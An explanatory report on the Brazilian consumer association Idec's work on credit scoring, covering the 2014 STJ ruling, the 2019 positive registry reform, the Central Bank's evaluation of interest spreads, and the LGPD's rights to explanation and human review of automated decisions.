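# Idec's work on credit scoring and automated decisions about consumers in Brazil

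## Idec and how a Brazilian credit score works

Idec is a non-profit Brazilian consumer association based in São Paulo. It was long called the Instituto Brasileiro de Defesa do Consumidor, but in 2024 it used the name Instituto de Defesa de Consumidores. Its staff have campaigned for years on credit scoring, in which a private company rates how likely a person is to pay a debt and sells the rating to banks, shops and other businesses. The rating usually runs from 0 to 1,000. Someone with a low rating can be refused a loan, a purchase in instalments or even a mobile phone contract, and often doesn't know how the company calculated the rating.

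### The association and its digital rights programme

Marilena Lazzarini and a group of volunteers founded Idec on 21 July 1987. Lazzarini, an agronomist, had run Procon, São Paulo's state consumer agency, from 1983 to 1987. In Idec's *25 anos ao lado dos brasileiros*, she recalled that the group had learned a great deal about consumer disputes at Procon but had also run into the limits of a state body. Idec began by suing banks over savings that depositors had lost under a 1987 anti-inflation plan, and by its count it recovered almost R$152 million for its members.

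Lazzarini told Idec in an interview that members' fees and donations kept the association alive in its early years. Members still give Idec its mandate, but foundations abroad now pay for most of its work. In 2019 it took in R$25.2 million, of which 65.9% came from international cooperation, 28.4% from contributions and 2.6% from individual donations. Idec's *Audiência Pública CVT* (2022), a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, put membership at 7,000. Two years later Idec counted almost 4,000 members, 30,000 supporters and 17 international philanthropic funders. In Idec's *2023 Relatório de atividades*, the director, Carlota Aquino, wrote that Idec accepts no money from companies, governments or political parties, and the 2019 accounts show no corporate donations, sponsorship or government grants.

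Idec's work on scoring belongs to its telecommunications and digital rights programme, which Diogo Moyses Rodrigues coordinated in 2019, with Bárbara Simão and Juliana Oms as researchers. Idec said the programme's aim was respect for the rights to information, transparency, non-discrimination and the protection of personal data. That year the association was also worried about plans for a "health score", which would use people's medical conditions and habits to set the price of their health plans. In July it wrote about the plans to the health insurance regulator, the federal medical council, the insurers' association and the clinic company Dr. Consulta. The regulator answered that the law forbids the practice, and Dr. Consulta backed away from its announced plans.

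Idec began its discussion of algorithms with credit scoring partly because scoring already had rules. Oms (2020), in *Pontuação de crédito, proteção de dados, transparência*, a report on a panel that Idec organised at the Brazilian Internet Forum, presented scoring as a working example of algorithm governance. Its successes and failures could guide the treatment of insurance, health plans and anything else that sorts customers by predicted behaviour. Credit also had a link to Brazil's Consumer Code, which Idec had spent three decades enforcing. Simão told the same panel that American rules of the 1970s on fair access and discrimination had influenced the Code.

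### From the request to the decision

Simão (2020), in *Pontuação de crédito, proteção de dados e transparência*, the slides for that panel, drew the credit relation as a triangle between the consumer, the lender or shop, and the credit bureau. The consumer asks the lender for a loan, a card or time to pay. The lender, which Brazilian law calls the *consulente* (the party that consults), then queries the bureau, a company that collects data on people's payments. The bureau runs its model and returns a score, and the lender says yes or no, or sets a limit and a price.

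The bureau therefore does not refuse anyone credit. A lender may add its own formula to the bureau's, and it may turn down an applicant with an excellent score. Justice Maria Isabel Gallotti wrote in a 2014 opinion, quoted at length in Costa's (2020) *Serviço de Proteção ao Crédito e o Sistema “Credit Scoring”*, that even a favourable projection does not oblige a merchant to contract with anyone. This division of labour is awkward for rejected consumers, because the lender can blame the score and the bureau can answer that it did not make the decision.

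Banks are not the only companies that use credit scores. Simão cited a 2019 story in the newspaper O Globo about young people without a credit history who struggled to get services. One man could not get a mobile phone plan because of a low score and was advised to take a family plan instead.

Brazil has few credit bureaus. Leonardo Bessa, a public prosecutor in the Federal District who also sat on the panel, counted four in 2020 and said they guard their formulas because they compete on them. *Nota de Crédito no Brasil*, an undated leaflet by the bureaus' national association, ANBC, refers to five main bureaus authorised by the Central Bank. Serasa and Boa Vista are two of the established bureaus. Both sell information and analysis but, as Costa points out, neither is a bank, and the credit risk stays with the lender.

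According to ANBC, a higher score means a higher probability that the person will pay instalments on time. Justice Paulo de Tarso Sanseverino, who wrote the leading opinion in the 2014 case, explained how the score is calculated. The company chooses "decision variables", which are factors that business experience has shown to be relevant to repayment. It uses statistics to assign points to each variable, and the points make up the final score. The variables he listed include payment history, age, sex, marital status, occupation, income, number of dependants and address.

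A score thus describes a group. Sanseverino quoted the description of one commercial product, SCPC Score Crédito, which sorts consumers into risk bands by the average default expected in each. Someone who has never missed a payment may fall into a poor band because people who resemble them on the chosen variables have missed theirs. The score can therefore be wrong about that person even when it is accurate for the band as a whole.

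Payment data include negative data, which record debts a person has failed to pay, and positive data, which record payments the person has made. Bessa told the forum that Brazilian bureaus worked mainly with negative data and then wanted more. With negative data alone, a lender cannot tell a customer with ten years of punctual payments from one who has never borrowed, and careful payers end up bearing the cost of other people's defaults through their interest rates. In *Entre privacidade e eficiência econômica*, a master's dissertation on how Brazil came to regulate scoring, Simão (2022) likewise argues that a more accurate picture of each borrower should let banks lower their rates. Simão weighs this benefit against the opacity of the methods and the risk of discrimination against vulnerable groups.

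Incorrect negative data can quickly harm a consumer. In a São Paulo case that Costa describes, a bank put a man on a defaulters' list, which lowered his score, but could not prove where the debt came from. The state appeals court ordered his earlier score restored and held the bank liable for moral damages, the Brazilian term for compensation for non-financial harm.

### The laws, in order

Five legal steps govern all this, and they do not fit together neatly. The Consumer Code of 1990 came first. Its article 43 gives people access to the files that companies keep on them, and Bessa credited it with starting data protection in Brazil. A company that lists someone as a defaulter without prior notice owes moral damages under the same article, as the STJ's *Direito do Consumidor* (2015) records. (The STJ, the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, is the country's highest court for federal law outside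 constitutional matters.)

In 2011 Congress passed Law 12.414, which created the positive registry, or Cadastro Positivo, a database of payments made. At first people had to opt in. The STJ ruled on scoring in 2014. The general data protection law (LGPD), passed in 2018, made "protection of credit" a separate legal basis for processing personal data, and its article 20 lets people ask for a review of automated decisions. In 2019 Congress amended the positive registry law so that people are enrolled automatically unless they opt out.

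### The 2014 ruling

By 2014 the state court in Rio Grande do Sul alone had some 80,000 cases on scoring, most of them about whether a consumer could claim moral damages because a company had scored them without asking. The STJ chose sample appeals, decided them on 12 November 2014 and set a general thesis for the rest, numbered Theme 710. In October 2015 it condensed the core of the thesis into a one-sentence statement of settled case law, *Súmula 550* (2015).

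The court held that credit scoring is a method of assessing risk by statistical models, not a register or database of consumers. This classification matters because the rules on opening a file about someone apply to databases, and in 2014 a bureau needed a person's consent to open a file in the positive registry. If a score is only a calculation on data already in the market, those rules do not apply to it, and the company may score people without asking them. The court found the practice lawful based on two articles of the positive registry law.

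In exchange, any consumer may ask which personal information went into the score and where the data came from. In its summary of Theme 710, the STJ adds that credit assessment must respect privacy and "maximum transparency" in business dealings, as the Consumer Code and the positive registry law require.

The limits have consequences, though narrow ones. A company that oversteps them abuses its right, and the court then allows strict liability, which needs no proof of fault. The provider of the score, the database manager, the source of the data and the lender may all answer for the harm together. STJ precedents name two situations in which moral damages are due:

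- the score used excessive information, meaning data unconnected to credit risk, or sensitive information;
- the consumer proves a wrongful refusal of credit that resulted from incorrect or outdated data.

Consumers are not entitled to compensation just because they have a low score or discover that a company has been scoring them for years. This was a defeat for most of the plaintiffs in Rio Grande do Sul. The second situation is also hard for consumers to prove, because they must show a refusal, an error in the data and a link between the two, while the lender and the bureau hold most of the evidence.

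Some of the justices thought consumers had won anyway. João Otávio de Noronha argued that scoring benefits honest people who pay on time and want credit with less paperwork and fewer guarantees. He gave the pre-approved limits at cash machines as an example.

The court exempted scoring from the database rules, yet it relied on Law 12.414, a law about databases, for the permission to score, the ban on excessive and sensitive data, and the shared liability. Idec's objection starts close to this tension.

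### Is a score personal data?

Simão put the objection to the forum on 27 October 2020. She argued that the ruling had left Brazil with separate legal regimes for two very similar things, the positive registry under its own statute and the score under rules that the STJ had made. She asked whether it still made sense, with the LGPD in force, to hold that a score is not personal data. She also warned that the definition could be applied to other technologies, such as facial recognition. Her concern was presumably that if a number computed about a person counts as a method and not as data, a company that computes something from a person's face can try the same defence.

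The second half of this argument is weaker, and Idec's own records of it differ. According to Oms's report, Simão attributed to the STJ the view that a score is not personal data, but Simão's slides use the court's actual term, "not a database". Súmula 550 does not decide whether the score is personal data, and it expressly treats the inputs as personal information. The LGPD defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and a score attached to a named applicant clearly fits that definition. Idec was right to fear the broader reading, because a bureau would gain from it, but the court had not adopted it.

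The complaint about two regimes holds up better. The 2019 reform narrowed the gap, since the positive registry no longer requires prior consent either, but did not close it. In a November 2025 opinion, Gallotti (2025) wrote that a bureau may open a file on someone and share the score without consent, but needs the person's express consent to share the credit history. The score can therefore be shared more freely than the history it summarizes.

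Judges have also had to decide how broadly the 2014 ruling applies. The STJ (2024) read Theme 710 and Súmula 550 as dealing specifically with scoring, so a bureau could not rely on them to justify giving people's registration details to third parties. The court presumed moral damages in that case. A year later, Gallotti took the opposite view, that disclosing personal data does not in itself amount to moral damage. Consumers whose details a bureau has leaked to its clients therefore cannot be sure which view will prevail.

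Bessa, a panelist who had spent 18 years in a consumer protection unit, sided with the court on consent. He said bureaus used to give lenders only the information and let them judge it, but later began giving them a grade. He agreed that bureaus may do this without asking the consumer. However, he thought they should publish their policy on what they collect and give consumers access to the main elements of the analysis. He acknowledged that this is hard to reconcile with trade secrecy, because bureaus compete on their formulas. He also thought the authorities need not wait for new regulation, because the Procons could already inspect bureaus under the positive registry law.

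Simão did not ask the panel to bring consent back. She and Bessa disagreed about less than might be expected from the session's title, which asked whether the conciliation was difficult. Both accepted that companies will score people who never agreed to it and thought those people were entitled to know far more about how they are scored.

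## The 2019 reform and the data that feed the score

Idec once objected to companies scoring people without asking them. For a decade it opposed the positive registry, then it opposed the plan to enrol everyone in it, and it lost both times. By mid-2019 it had turned to the narrower question of which data the bureaus put into the score.

### From a request for delay to open opposition

In 2009 the Senate was about to vote on a bill that would have set up a positive registry and amended the Consumer Code. According to the news site Rede Notícia, Idec wrote to the government's leader in the Senate, the finance minister and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. It asked for a 30-day postponement so that the public could join the discussion, and for a veto if the government would not wait. Its main worry was that consumers would not know which data companies passed on, to whom or why, and it doubted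 that even a very specific law could control where the information ended up. Lisa Gunn, then Idec's executive coordinator, did not dispute the aim of cheaper credit, but said it was important enough to deserve a longer debate, without which the bill might become a trap for consumers. In a short undated notice, *Consumidores monitorados*, Idec went further and rejected the registry outright.

Brazil created its credit registry, the cadastro positivo, in 2011, but people had to sign up and few did. After about six years, Brazil's Central Bank counted just over five million people in the registry and blamed the low number on the need for authorisation and the paperwork. A new bill, PLP 441 of 2017, therefore proposed that credit bureaus enrol everyone who did not object. The Chamber of Deputies approved its main text on 9 May 2018, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova texto principal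 do cadastro positivo, que obriga inclusão de dados*.

Later that month, with amendments still to be voted on, Rafael Zanatta of Idec's digital rights programme explained the association's position to the news outlet Brasil de Fato. He said that only 6 million of 120 million economically active adults had joined the registry, that they paid the same interest rates as before, and that their scores plunged if they missed a bill one month. Zanatta argued that automatic enrolment violated the constitutional protection of private life and that the registry could lead to discrimination between consumers. He also objected that the bill let bureaus combine a person's data with those of close relatives, and that no public body supervised the companies, so consumers would be exposed to errors in their files.

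The claim about interest rates was probably accurate, but it was weak evidence against the reform, because people who joined the registry were unlikely to get cheaper loans while the main lenders ignored it. In Banco Central do Brasil's *Análise dos efeitos do Cadastro Positivo* (2021), the five largest banks reported that they had not used registry data in lending decisions while enrolment was voluntary. Too few people had enrolled, and the sample leaned towards risky borrowers because the bureaus had signed up many of them at debt renegotiation fairs. No bureau sold scores based on positive data until six years after the 2011 law took effect.

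In the Chamber, left-wing parties tried to keep enrolment voluntary. Supporters of the change replied that it would lower average rates, according to Congresso em Foco's *Inclusão compulsória em cadastro de bons pagadores passa na Câmara*. The Chamber sent the bill back to the Senate, and President Jair Bolsonaro signed it on 8 April 2019. The government expected the registry to grow to as many as 130 million people, according to Agência Brasil (2019).

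### What Complementary Law 166 changed

*Lei nº 12.414, de 9 de junho de 2011* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2011), as amended, lets a credit bureau open a file on anyone without permission. The bureau must notify the person within 30 days and explain how to cancel the file, unless another bureau already has one on them. It must also wait 60 days before lenders can see any of its contents.

Leaving is free and fairly simple. A person can ask any one bureau by telephone, on paper or online. That bureau has two working days to close the file and pass the request to the others, which have the same deadline. People can also object in advance or rejoin later.

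Under the law, the data come from banks and other institutions that the Central Bank authorises, from anyone who grants credit or sells in instalments, and from providers of water, sewerage, electricity, gas and telecommunications. Utilities could previously choose whether to send data. The reform required them to, but set no penalty for refusing. In 2021 the Central Bank found that most data on water, electricity and gas bills, which could help people without a bank account, were still missing.

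Article 3 limits what a bureau may record. It bans "excessive" information and sensitive information, meaning social and ethnic origin, health, genetics, sexual orientation, and political, religious and philosophical convictions. Article 7-A, which the reform added, limits what may go into the score of a person in the registry. It repeats most of the list but replaces sexual orientation with sex, which the STJ had described in 2014 as a normal variable in scoring. Bureaus may not lower a score because someone checked their own file. They also may not use data about other people, except first-degree relatives and economic dependants.

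That exception supports Zanatta's complaint about relatives. A father's unpaid bills may legally count against his daughter.

### The bureaus' answer on consent

In late 2018, while the bill was pending, the credit bureaus' association, ANBC, replied to its critics point by point in a leaflet. The leaflet does not name Idec, but Idec had raised several of the objections. The first was that automatic enrolment contradicted the new LGPD, because people have a right to decide what happens to their data. ANBC answered that consent is only one of ten legal bases for processing data, that "protection of credit" is another, and that the LGPD does not rank them.

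The bureaus had the stronger argument, since the wording of the LGPD supports them on consent. An advisory group to the ANPD, the data protection authority, has since taken a similar position in *Proteção ao crédito e prevenção à fraude* (Vainzof, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), which calls a model centred only on consent outdated and relies instead on the accountability of whoever holds the data. Business representatives had a strong presence in that group, and its list of interviews includes Serasa Experian, ANBC and the banks' federation but no consumer association.

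A legal basis, however, only determines whether a company may process data. The LGPD's principles of adequacy, necessity and non-discrimination still limit which data it may use, and Idec relied on them in its next action.

ANBC's other answers are less convincing. It wrote that the bureaus' databases hold no data on family members, which may be true in practice, but the law does not require it. The amended text forbids bureaus from using the history of someone who has left the registry to calculate another person's score. That rule would have little purpose if bureaus never used one person's data to score another.

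On supervision, ANBC conceded that Brazil did not yet have a data protection authority, but pointed to the Procons, public prosecutors and consumers themselves, who could check their files at any time. Zanatta's fear about errors was well founded. Banco Central do Brasil reported about 766,000 challenges to registry data between July 2019 and February 2021, of which the companies that supplied the data had left some 178,800 unresolved. The law gives people a right to correction within ten days but sets no specific penalty for suppliers that miss their deadlines.

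### Four questions to the bureaus

The new rules took effect on 9 July 2019. Ten days later Idec wrote to Elias Sfeir, ANBC's executive president. Idec's *Dados dos consumidores no Cadastro Positivo* (2019) does not ask for consent to be restored. It argues that consumers now needed above all to know exactly which data would make up their scores, and it asks:

1. Which specific sources do the bureaus use to compose the score?
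2. Which sources do they use, or plan to use, beyond those that the law names?
3. Which specific data go into the score, or will go into it?
4. Which data do they use, or will they use, beyond those that the law describes?

Idec gave ANBC ten days from receipt to answer. There appears to be no published reply.

ANBC's general publications partly answer the first and third questions. ANBC's e-book on the registry (2024) lists the stored data as the amount, the number of instalments, the due dates and the payment dates. These data cover loans, financing, credit cards and continuous services such as telephone, sanitation, energy and gas. But the e-book says only that the score draws on "various" information, including these payment data. ANBC's *Questions and answers* likewise describes the sources only as companies that do business and credit operations with consumers.

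The public knows what the registry contains, but not everything that enters the score. Banco Central do Brasil says that scores from before the reform used information the bureaus had collected directly, especially records of unpaid debts from banks, shops and utilities, "among others". Idec's second and fourth questions were about what "among others" covers.

### When is information excessive?

The letter's main legal argument was based on the ban on excessive information, which the law defines as information "not linked" to the analysis of credit risk. Bárbara Simão, who had signed the letter, told the 2020 internet forum that this definition is circular, according to Oms. The company decides what belongs in its analysis, so it also decides what is excessive. Simão asked what would happen if a bureau could show statistically that people's browsing was related to credit risk, but she did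 not accuse any bureau of doing this.

Suppose a bureau obtains the browsing histories of 100,000 borrowers. Among those who visit betting sites late at night, 10% later default, compared with 5% of the rest. The visits help predict default, so the bureau can say they are linked to credit risk. It can say the same of a borrower's phone model or the hour at which they shop, if those also correlate with default. The ban would then exclude only data that don't help predict default, which a bureau has no reason to buy. Idec is right that on this reading the ban would prevent almost nothing, though "circular" may not be quite the right word, since an outsider could check a statistical link. The STJ's 2014 test also depends on a connection to credit risk, so it has the same weakness.

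Idec's letter quotes the statute, which can be read more strictly. Article 3 allows a bureau to store only information that is "necessary" to assess a person's economic situation. A lender can assess a person's debts, income and payments without knowing whether they visited a betting site. Article 5 allows companies to use personal data only for the purpose for which they collected them. A website that logs visits to sell advertising did not collect that data to assess credit. This may be Idec's strongest argument, because it does not depend on how well the data predict default.

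Sensitive data are another obstacle. A browsing history may include visits to the website of a clinic, a church or a political party, and the law bans information on health and on religious or political beliefs, even if it is predictive. The bureau would have to filter out these visits, as well as any that seem harmless but indicate the same information, just as a postal code can indicate race.

These rules have gaps, though. The necessity test applies to what a bureau stores in the registry, but article 7-A, which covers the score itself, includes only the test of a link to credit risk. Vainzof and colleagues stress that the positive registry law governs only registry databases, not credit activity as a whole. If they are right, the ban would not cover a bank that adds browsing data to its own formula, and only the LGPD's general principles would apply.

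Simão wanted the authorities to settle the matter by interpreting the law narrowly. She thought bureaus should use only the data necessary for credit analysis, which in her view excludes browsing and social network data. On the same panel, Marília Monteiro, who worked on public policy at the digital bank Nubank, pointed to a drawback of relying on too little information, since data that go beyond defaults can bring people into the financial system. She was defending the positive registry, but a lender could make the same argument for browsing data. Utility payments are a better solution than browsing data because they show whether someone without a bank account pays bills and reveal much less about the rest of that person's life.

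### Did borrowers pay less?

Complementary Law 166 required the Central Bank to report on whether the reform had raised or lowered banks' spreads, the gap between the interest rate a bank pays for funds and the rate it charges borrowers. The Central Bank's April 2021 evaluation is the best evidence on Idec's claim that the registry brought no benefit.

Banco Central do Brasil used the fact that the new scores, with registry data, did not go on sale for everyone at once. It looked at people who took an unsecured personal loan from an institution for the first time between August and December 2020, leaving out loans repaid through payroll deductions. It then compared those whose new score was on sale with similar borrowers whose score was not. In simplified notation, it estimated

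$$\ln(r) = \alpha + \beta P + \gamma S + \text{bank-month} + \text{town-month} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon$$

Here *r* is the interest rate, *P* is 1 if at least one bureau was selling a new score for the borrower and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the old score without registry data. The controls include age, sex, income, and the size and term of the loan. The bank-month term allows the Bank to compare loans that the same lender made in the same month. This removes differences in the lender's funding costs, so the Bank can treat a change in the rate as a change in the spread.

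The estimate of β was −0.104, which the Bank reports as spreads 10.4% lower on average, or 31 percentage points at the sample's average rate of 299% a year. A loan at that rate would therefore cost about 268% a year, which is still extremely expensive.

The gain depended on how much the registry data improved a borrower's score. For the quarter of borrowers whose scores improved most, spreads were 15.9% lower than in the comparison group. For the quarter with the worst changes, which included most of the people whose scores fell, the Bank found no statistically significant difference.

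Zanatta's 2018 statement was about the voluntary registry, so the evaluation does not show that he was wrong at the time, but it means Idec can no longer say there is no evidence of benefit. Some new borrowers, mainly those whose scores rose, probably paid less because of the reform.

One weakness of the comparison, which the Bank acknowledges, is that only about 5% of the sample, or roughly 200 of the 3,904 loans in the full model, had no new score on sale. To check for hidden differences between the groups, the Bank ran a placebo test on loans from August 2019, before the new scores were on sale, and found no significant effect. But that test had only about 30 loans in the comparison group. Its estimate was −0.058 with a standard error of 0.086, which is compatible with an effect as large as the main one, so the test does little to rule out hidden differences. The difference between the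 top and bottom quarters is stronger evidence because it compares groups of similar size and does not depend on the few borrowers without a score.

All the loans date from the pandemic, and the Bank warns against generalising from them. The Bank also knew only whether a score was on sale, not whether the lender had used it. The large banks told it that they had not yet seen any change in their pricing. The sample includes only people who got a loan, not those whom a bank refused because of a worse score, so the study cannot test Idec's concern about exclusion. There could be many such people, since by the bureaus' own estimates for December 2020, registry data moved 26% of those enrolled into a higher-risk band and 41% into a lower-risk one.

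Enrolment has since become close to universal. At the end of 2020, the registry included at least 100 million people, and just under 330,000 had left. By 2024, the registry held 167 million records and covered 87.17% of the economically active population, according to ANBC's *5 years of positive registration*. By comparison, 181.9 million people aged 15 or over had a valid taxpayer number in December 2024, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Cidadania Financeira* (2025). ANBC also reports that 81% of those who left have come back. Telephone and electricity companies now supply data, and water and sewerage companies are next.

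ANBC also reports that registry data improved the scores of 78% of the economically active population, almost double the 41% in the Central Bank's evaluation. The two figures are compatible because about three quarters of scores in the Bank's sample rose by at least seven points, but a rise of a few points often leaves a person in the same risk band, where a lender may treat them no differently. ANBC published no interest rate figure with its anniversary results.

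## The right to an explanation and to a review

Almost every Brazilian adult now has a file in the positive registry, so what a person can do after a refusal matters more than before. The main rights are in article 20 of the LGPD. Two presidents changed the article before the law took effect, and Idec spent 2019 trying to undo the changes.

### Four rights in one article

Under article 20, a person can ask a company to review a decision that affects their interests if the company made it solely by automated processing of personal data. The article expressly includes decisions that define someone's credit or consumer profile. The company must also give clear and adequate information about its criteria and procedures to anyone who asks, but it may withhold trade and industrial secrets. If it does, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

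Idec presented its own reading of the article to a congressional committee in 2019. Idec's *Tratamento de dados no setor privado, tratamento automatizado*, the slides for that hearing, describes article 20 as a form of due process against the mistakes of automated decisions and lists four rights:

1. to know the criteria and procedures behind the decision;
2. to oppose the decision;
3. to have a natural person, meaning a human being, review it;
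4. to petition the ANPD for an audit if the company does not provide the information.

Idec's list goes further than the law. Article 20 does not mention opposition, so the second right is Idec's inference. The ANPD can choose whether to audit, and it would look for discrimination rather than ordinary mistakes. The original law included the third right, but the government had removed it by the time of the hearing.

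Borrowers had some of these rights before the LGPD. The positive registry law lets them learn the main elements and criteria of a risk analysis and ask for a review of a fully automated decision. Idec described these rules, the Consumer Code and the STJ's 2014 ruling as a "microsystem" for credit, which the LGPD extended to all automated decisions. But the registry law never required a human to do the review, so that requirement was probably the most important thing the original article 20 added for people seeking credit.

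### How the law lost its human reviewer

The requirement lasted only a few months. In December 2018 President Michel Temer issued Provisional Measure 869, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into law. The measure created the ANPD and deleted the words "by a natural person" from article 20.

Idec told the hearing that algorithms are literal and cannot reflect or weigh things up. It warned that without a human reviewer, the same algorithms that had made a mistake would review it.

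Whether that matters depends on the mistake. If a person's file wrongly shows an unpaid debt, the bureau can delete the entry and the same program will calculate a better score, without anyone exercising judgement. But suppose the file is accurate, and the person missed three payments during a stay in hospital and has paid on time ever since. If the model has no variable for the hospital stay, running it again on the same data will give the same score, and only someone with authority to depart from the score can help. Idec was right about the second case. It overlooked that a company could use a different program for the review, though article 20 doesn't require this.

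In 2019, Congress restored the requirement for human review in a new paragraph that left the details to the ANPD. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph on 8 July, when he signed the rest of the bill as Law 13.853. In the Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), the government objected that making every fully automated decision open to human review would make the business plans of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable. It said the requirement would also affect credit risk analysis, and so reduce the supply of credit and influence its price, with consequences for inflation and monetary policy. The Central Bank was among the bodies that recommended the veto.

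The government overstated the burden. Companies would have had to review a decision only when a consumer asked, and the vetoed paragraph would have required the ANPD to consider a company's nature and size or the volume of its data processing. The ANPD could therefore have set lighter duties for start-ups, although it probably could not have exempted them completely.

The message also gives no figures for the effect on credit. Suppose a bank turns down a million applications a year, 2% of those applicants ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six full-time employees. These numbers are invented, and the reviews might take longer or lead to more lending losses, but it is hard to see how the cost could affect the inflation rate.

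A better objection to human review is that reviewers have biases of their own and tend to trust the automated result, as some respondents pointed out in a consultation that ANPD (2025) later summarised. A reviewer who always approves that result adds cost and delay without protecting the consumer.

Idec asked Congress to overturn the veto, arguing in *O Legislativo precisa defender os consumidores!* that people need human review to avoid discrimination and errors in automated models. It also complained that the president had vetoed consumer protections that the government's own leaders in Congress had accepted. The article doesn't answer the claim about the price of credit, the part of the government's case most likely to worry legislators. Idec acted with Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups that it belongs to. The coalition wanted Congress to reverse at least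 three of the nine vetoes to the bill, according to Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*.

Congress overturned five of the nine vetoes in September 2019, but on 2 October it upheld the one concerning the review of automated decisions. As a result, another machine may do the review, according to *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), published by Serpro, the federal data-processing company.

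In *Decisões automatizadas e a (in)efetiva tutela dos direitos e garantias fundamentais*, a law monograph that Bessa supervised, Cardoso (2020) argues that the change also weakened the right to an explanation, because a machine can now write the explanation too. This seems a smaller loss, since a program can probably list the factors that lowered a score more accurately than a call-centre employee can. Cardoso also suggests that the data protection officer, whom the LGPD already requires companies to appoint, could explain and review decisions. That might work at a small lender whose officer understands the model, but one officer could not handle 20,000 requests at a bank.

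### One refusal, two companies

The young man who could not get a mobile phone plan because of his low score shows how hard article 20 is to use. Suppose he asks for a review when the phone company requires a score of 500 and his is 430.

He starts with the phone company. This is the right place, because the positive registry law directs requests for review to the business that consulted the score. The company checks that its system applied the rule correctly, confirms the refusal and tells him to ask the bureau about the score.

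The bureau shows him the data it used and where they came from, as the STJ requires. If he finds an error, he can have the bureau correct it and then apply again. If the data are accurate, the bureau can answer that it only supplies a score and that the phone company made the decision. Both companies have then answered him truthfully, but his situation has not changed.

Simão raised this problem at the 2020 internet forum and, according to Oms, warned that the lender and the bureau could each shift responsibility for the review to the other.

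Human review would not necessarily solve the problem, because a useful review needs both the reasons for the score and the power to change the outcome. An employee of the phone company can reverse the refusal but sees only the score of 430, and the bureau analyst who can find out the reasons for it has no say over the phone contract.

The man can reasonably argue that both companies owe him a review. Calculating a score can count as a decision that defines his credit profile, so article 20 would require the bureau to review the score. The registry law would require the phone company to review the refusal. The STJ's rule that lender and bureau can share liability for harm fits this reading, although it concerns compensation, not review. Still, neither law requires the two companies to exchange information or makes either one responsible for a final answer.

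The phone company could also say that a shop assistant had turned the man down, since Article 20 covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means. If the assistant merely read the refusal from a screen, that defence should fail. Respondents to the ANPD's consultation broadly agreed that human participation has to be meaningful and that a company should not use a person to rubber-stamp the result.

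To close this gap, Idec (2022) proposed an article giving people a right to review by a natural person, in a letter to the Senate's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence. Idec described the wording as similar to the original LGPD, but the proposed article left out the word "solely". That would extend the right to decisions in which an employee relies on a score, which may be a bigger change than bringing back the human reviewer. Idec also wanted consumers to be able to contact reviewers directly, and said that nobody should be able to waive the right.

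If both companies refuse to help, the man can complain to the ANPD or sue. Cardoso notes that a judge can appoint an expert to examine the system. But someone who does not know how a score works may never suspect a violation, and so may see no reason to sue.

### What Idec counts as an explanation

The same 2022 letter contains Idec's fullest account of what a bureau should tell people. Idec argued that the bureau should explain why a person has a particular score. Besides listing the data, it should disclose the weight of each factor, the correlations the system made and the categories in which it placed the consumer.

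The difference is easy to see in the kind of points system that Justice Sanseverino described in 2014. Imagine that a bureau gives everyone 560 points to begin with and then adjusts the total:

$$560 - 90 - 80 + 40 = 430$$

The man loses 90 points for two late card payments and 80 because his credit history is only eight months old, and gains 40 because he owes little. From a list of data, he would learn that the bureau looked at his payments, history and debts. Under Idec's standard, he would learn that the late payments lowered his score most, and that the bureau had put him in a group of people with short histories, who default more often. He could then see that paying off his remaining debt would help little and that the penalty for his short history might shrink with time.

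Laudelina Pereira, a computer science master's student at the University of São Paulo, made a similar point at the 2020 forum, saying that knowing the reason gives people a chance to act, since paying bills on time is no longer enough. She had studied posts on the complaints website Reclame Aqui. One woman followed her score and wanted to understand its logic, but customer service told her only that it was a "system calculation". Another customer felt that the score served only to humiliate honest people. Oms does not identify the bureaus in these accounts, so they are not evidence about Serasa in particular. Because people go to complaints websites when something has gone wrong, the posts also cannot show how often bureaus give such answers.

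Idec has also addressed the public through the study *Pontuação de crédito e direitos dos consumidores: o desafio brasileiro*, a campaign called Caixa Preta do Crédito ("credit's black box") and a 2022 book. In a submission to the Senate on the AI bill, Idec (2024) describes these works as guidance for consumers on their rights under the positive registry and on risks such as poor information, discrimination and data leaks. Idec also cites the campaign to support its claim that scoring systems are opaque. The citation is weak because Idec ran the campaign itself, but the bureaus' failure to publish a full list of their data also supports the claim.

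Idec's standard goes beyond what existing law clearly requires. The STJ gives consumers a right to the first item, the data and their sources. The registry law adds the "main elements and criteria" of the analysis, and the LGPD adds "criteria and procedures". A consumer could argue that a criterion means little without its weight, but a bureau could reply that the legislature would have mentioned weights if it had wanted bureaus to disclose them.

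Complex models that don't have a fixed number of points for each factor raise a further difficulty. Idec said that if nobody can explain a model's result, audits and reviews must ensure accountability. In the same passage, it said that companies should not use such models where they affect consumers, because the Consumer Code requires clear information. These positions are hard to reconcile, and Idec repeated both in 2024. Taken literally, the second would bar bureaus from using some of their models even if they predicted default better and treated people more fairly.

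### Where trade secrecy should end

The main objection to Idec's standard is the commercial one Bessa had raised, that the bureaus' formulas compete with each other. Both the registry law and the LGPD protect business secrets in the same provisions that give people access to criteria. Oms adds that, under the STJ's ruling, intellectual property rules protect scoring.

If every explanation gave exact points, as in the example above, a competitor could collect explanations from a few hundred customers and reconstruct much of a bureau's formula. Some respondents to the ANPD's consultation also worried that people would use detailed explanations to manipulate the system. That worry is less convincing for payment data, because someone who learns that late payments lower the score and starts paying on time is doing what lenders want. Bessa himself said that transparency encourages good behaviour.

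In 2022 Idec argued that companies should be able to invoke secrecy only in specific and residual cases, and never to obstruct people's rights or public oversight. In its 2024 submission, Idec accepted that secrecy could cover all of the code, but said companies must publish their basic decision criteria and explain their decisions to the people affected.

This concession leaves open the hardest question, which is whether bureaus should disclose the weight of each factor. A weight is not code, but it is more than a basic criterion, and it is what bureaus most want to protect. Idec asked for the weights in 2022 and would have to say whether its 2024 position still includes them. As a compromise, a bureau could rank the factors without giving the points, for example by listing late payments first and short history second. That would tell the man with the score of 430 most of what he needs while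 revealing much less to a competitor.

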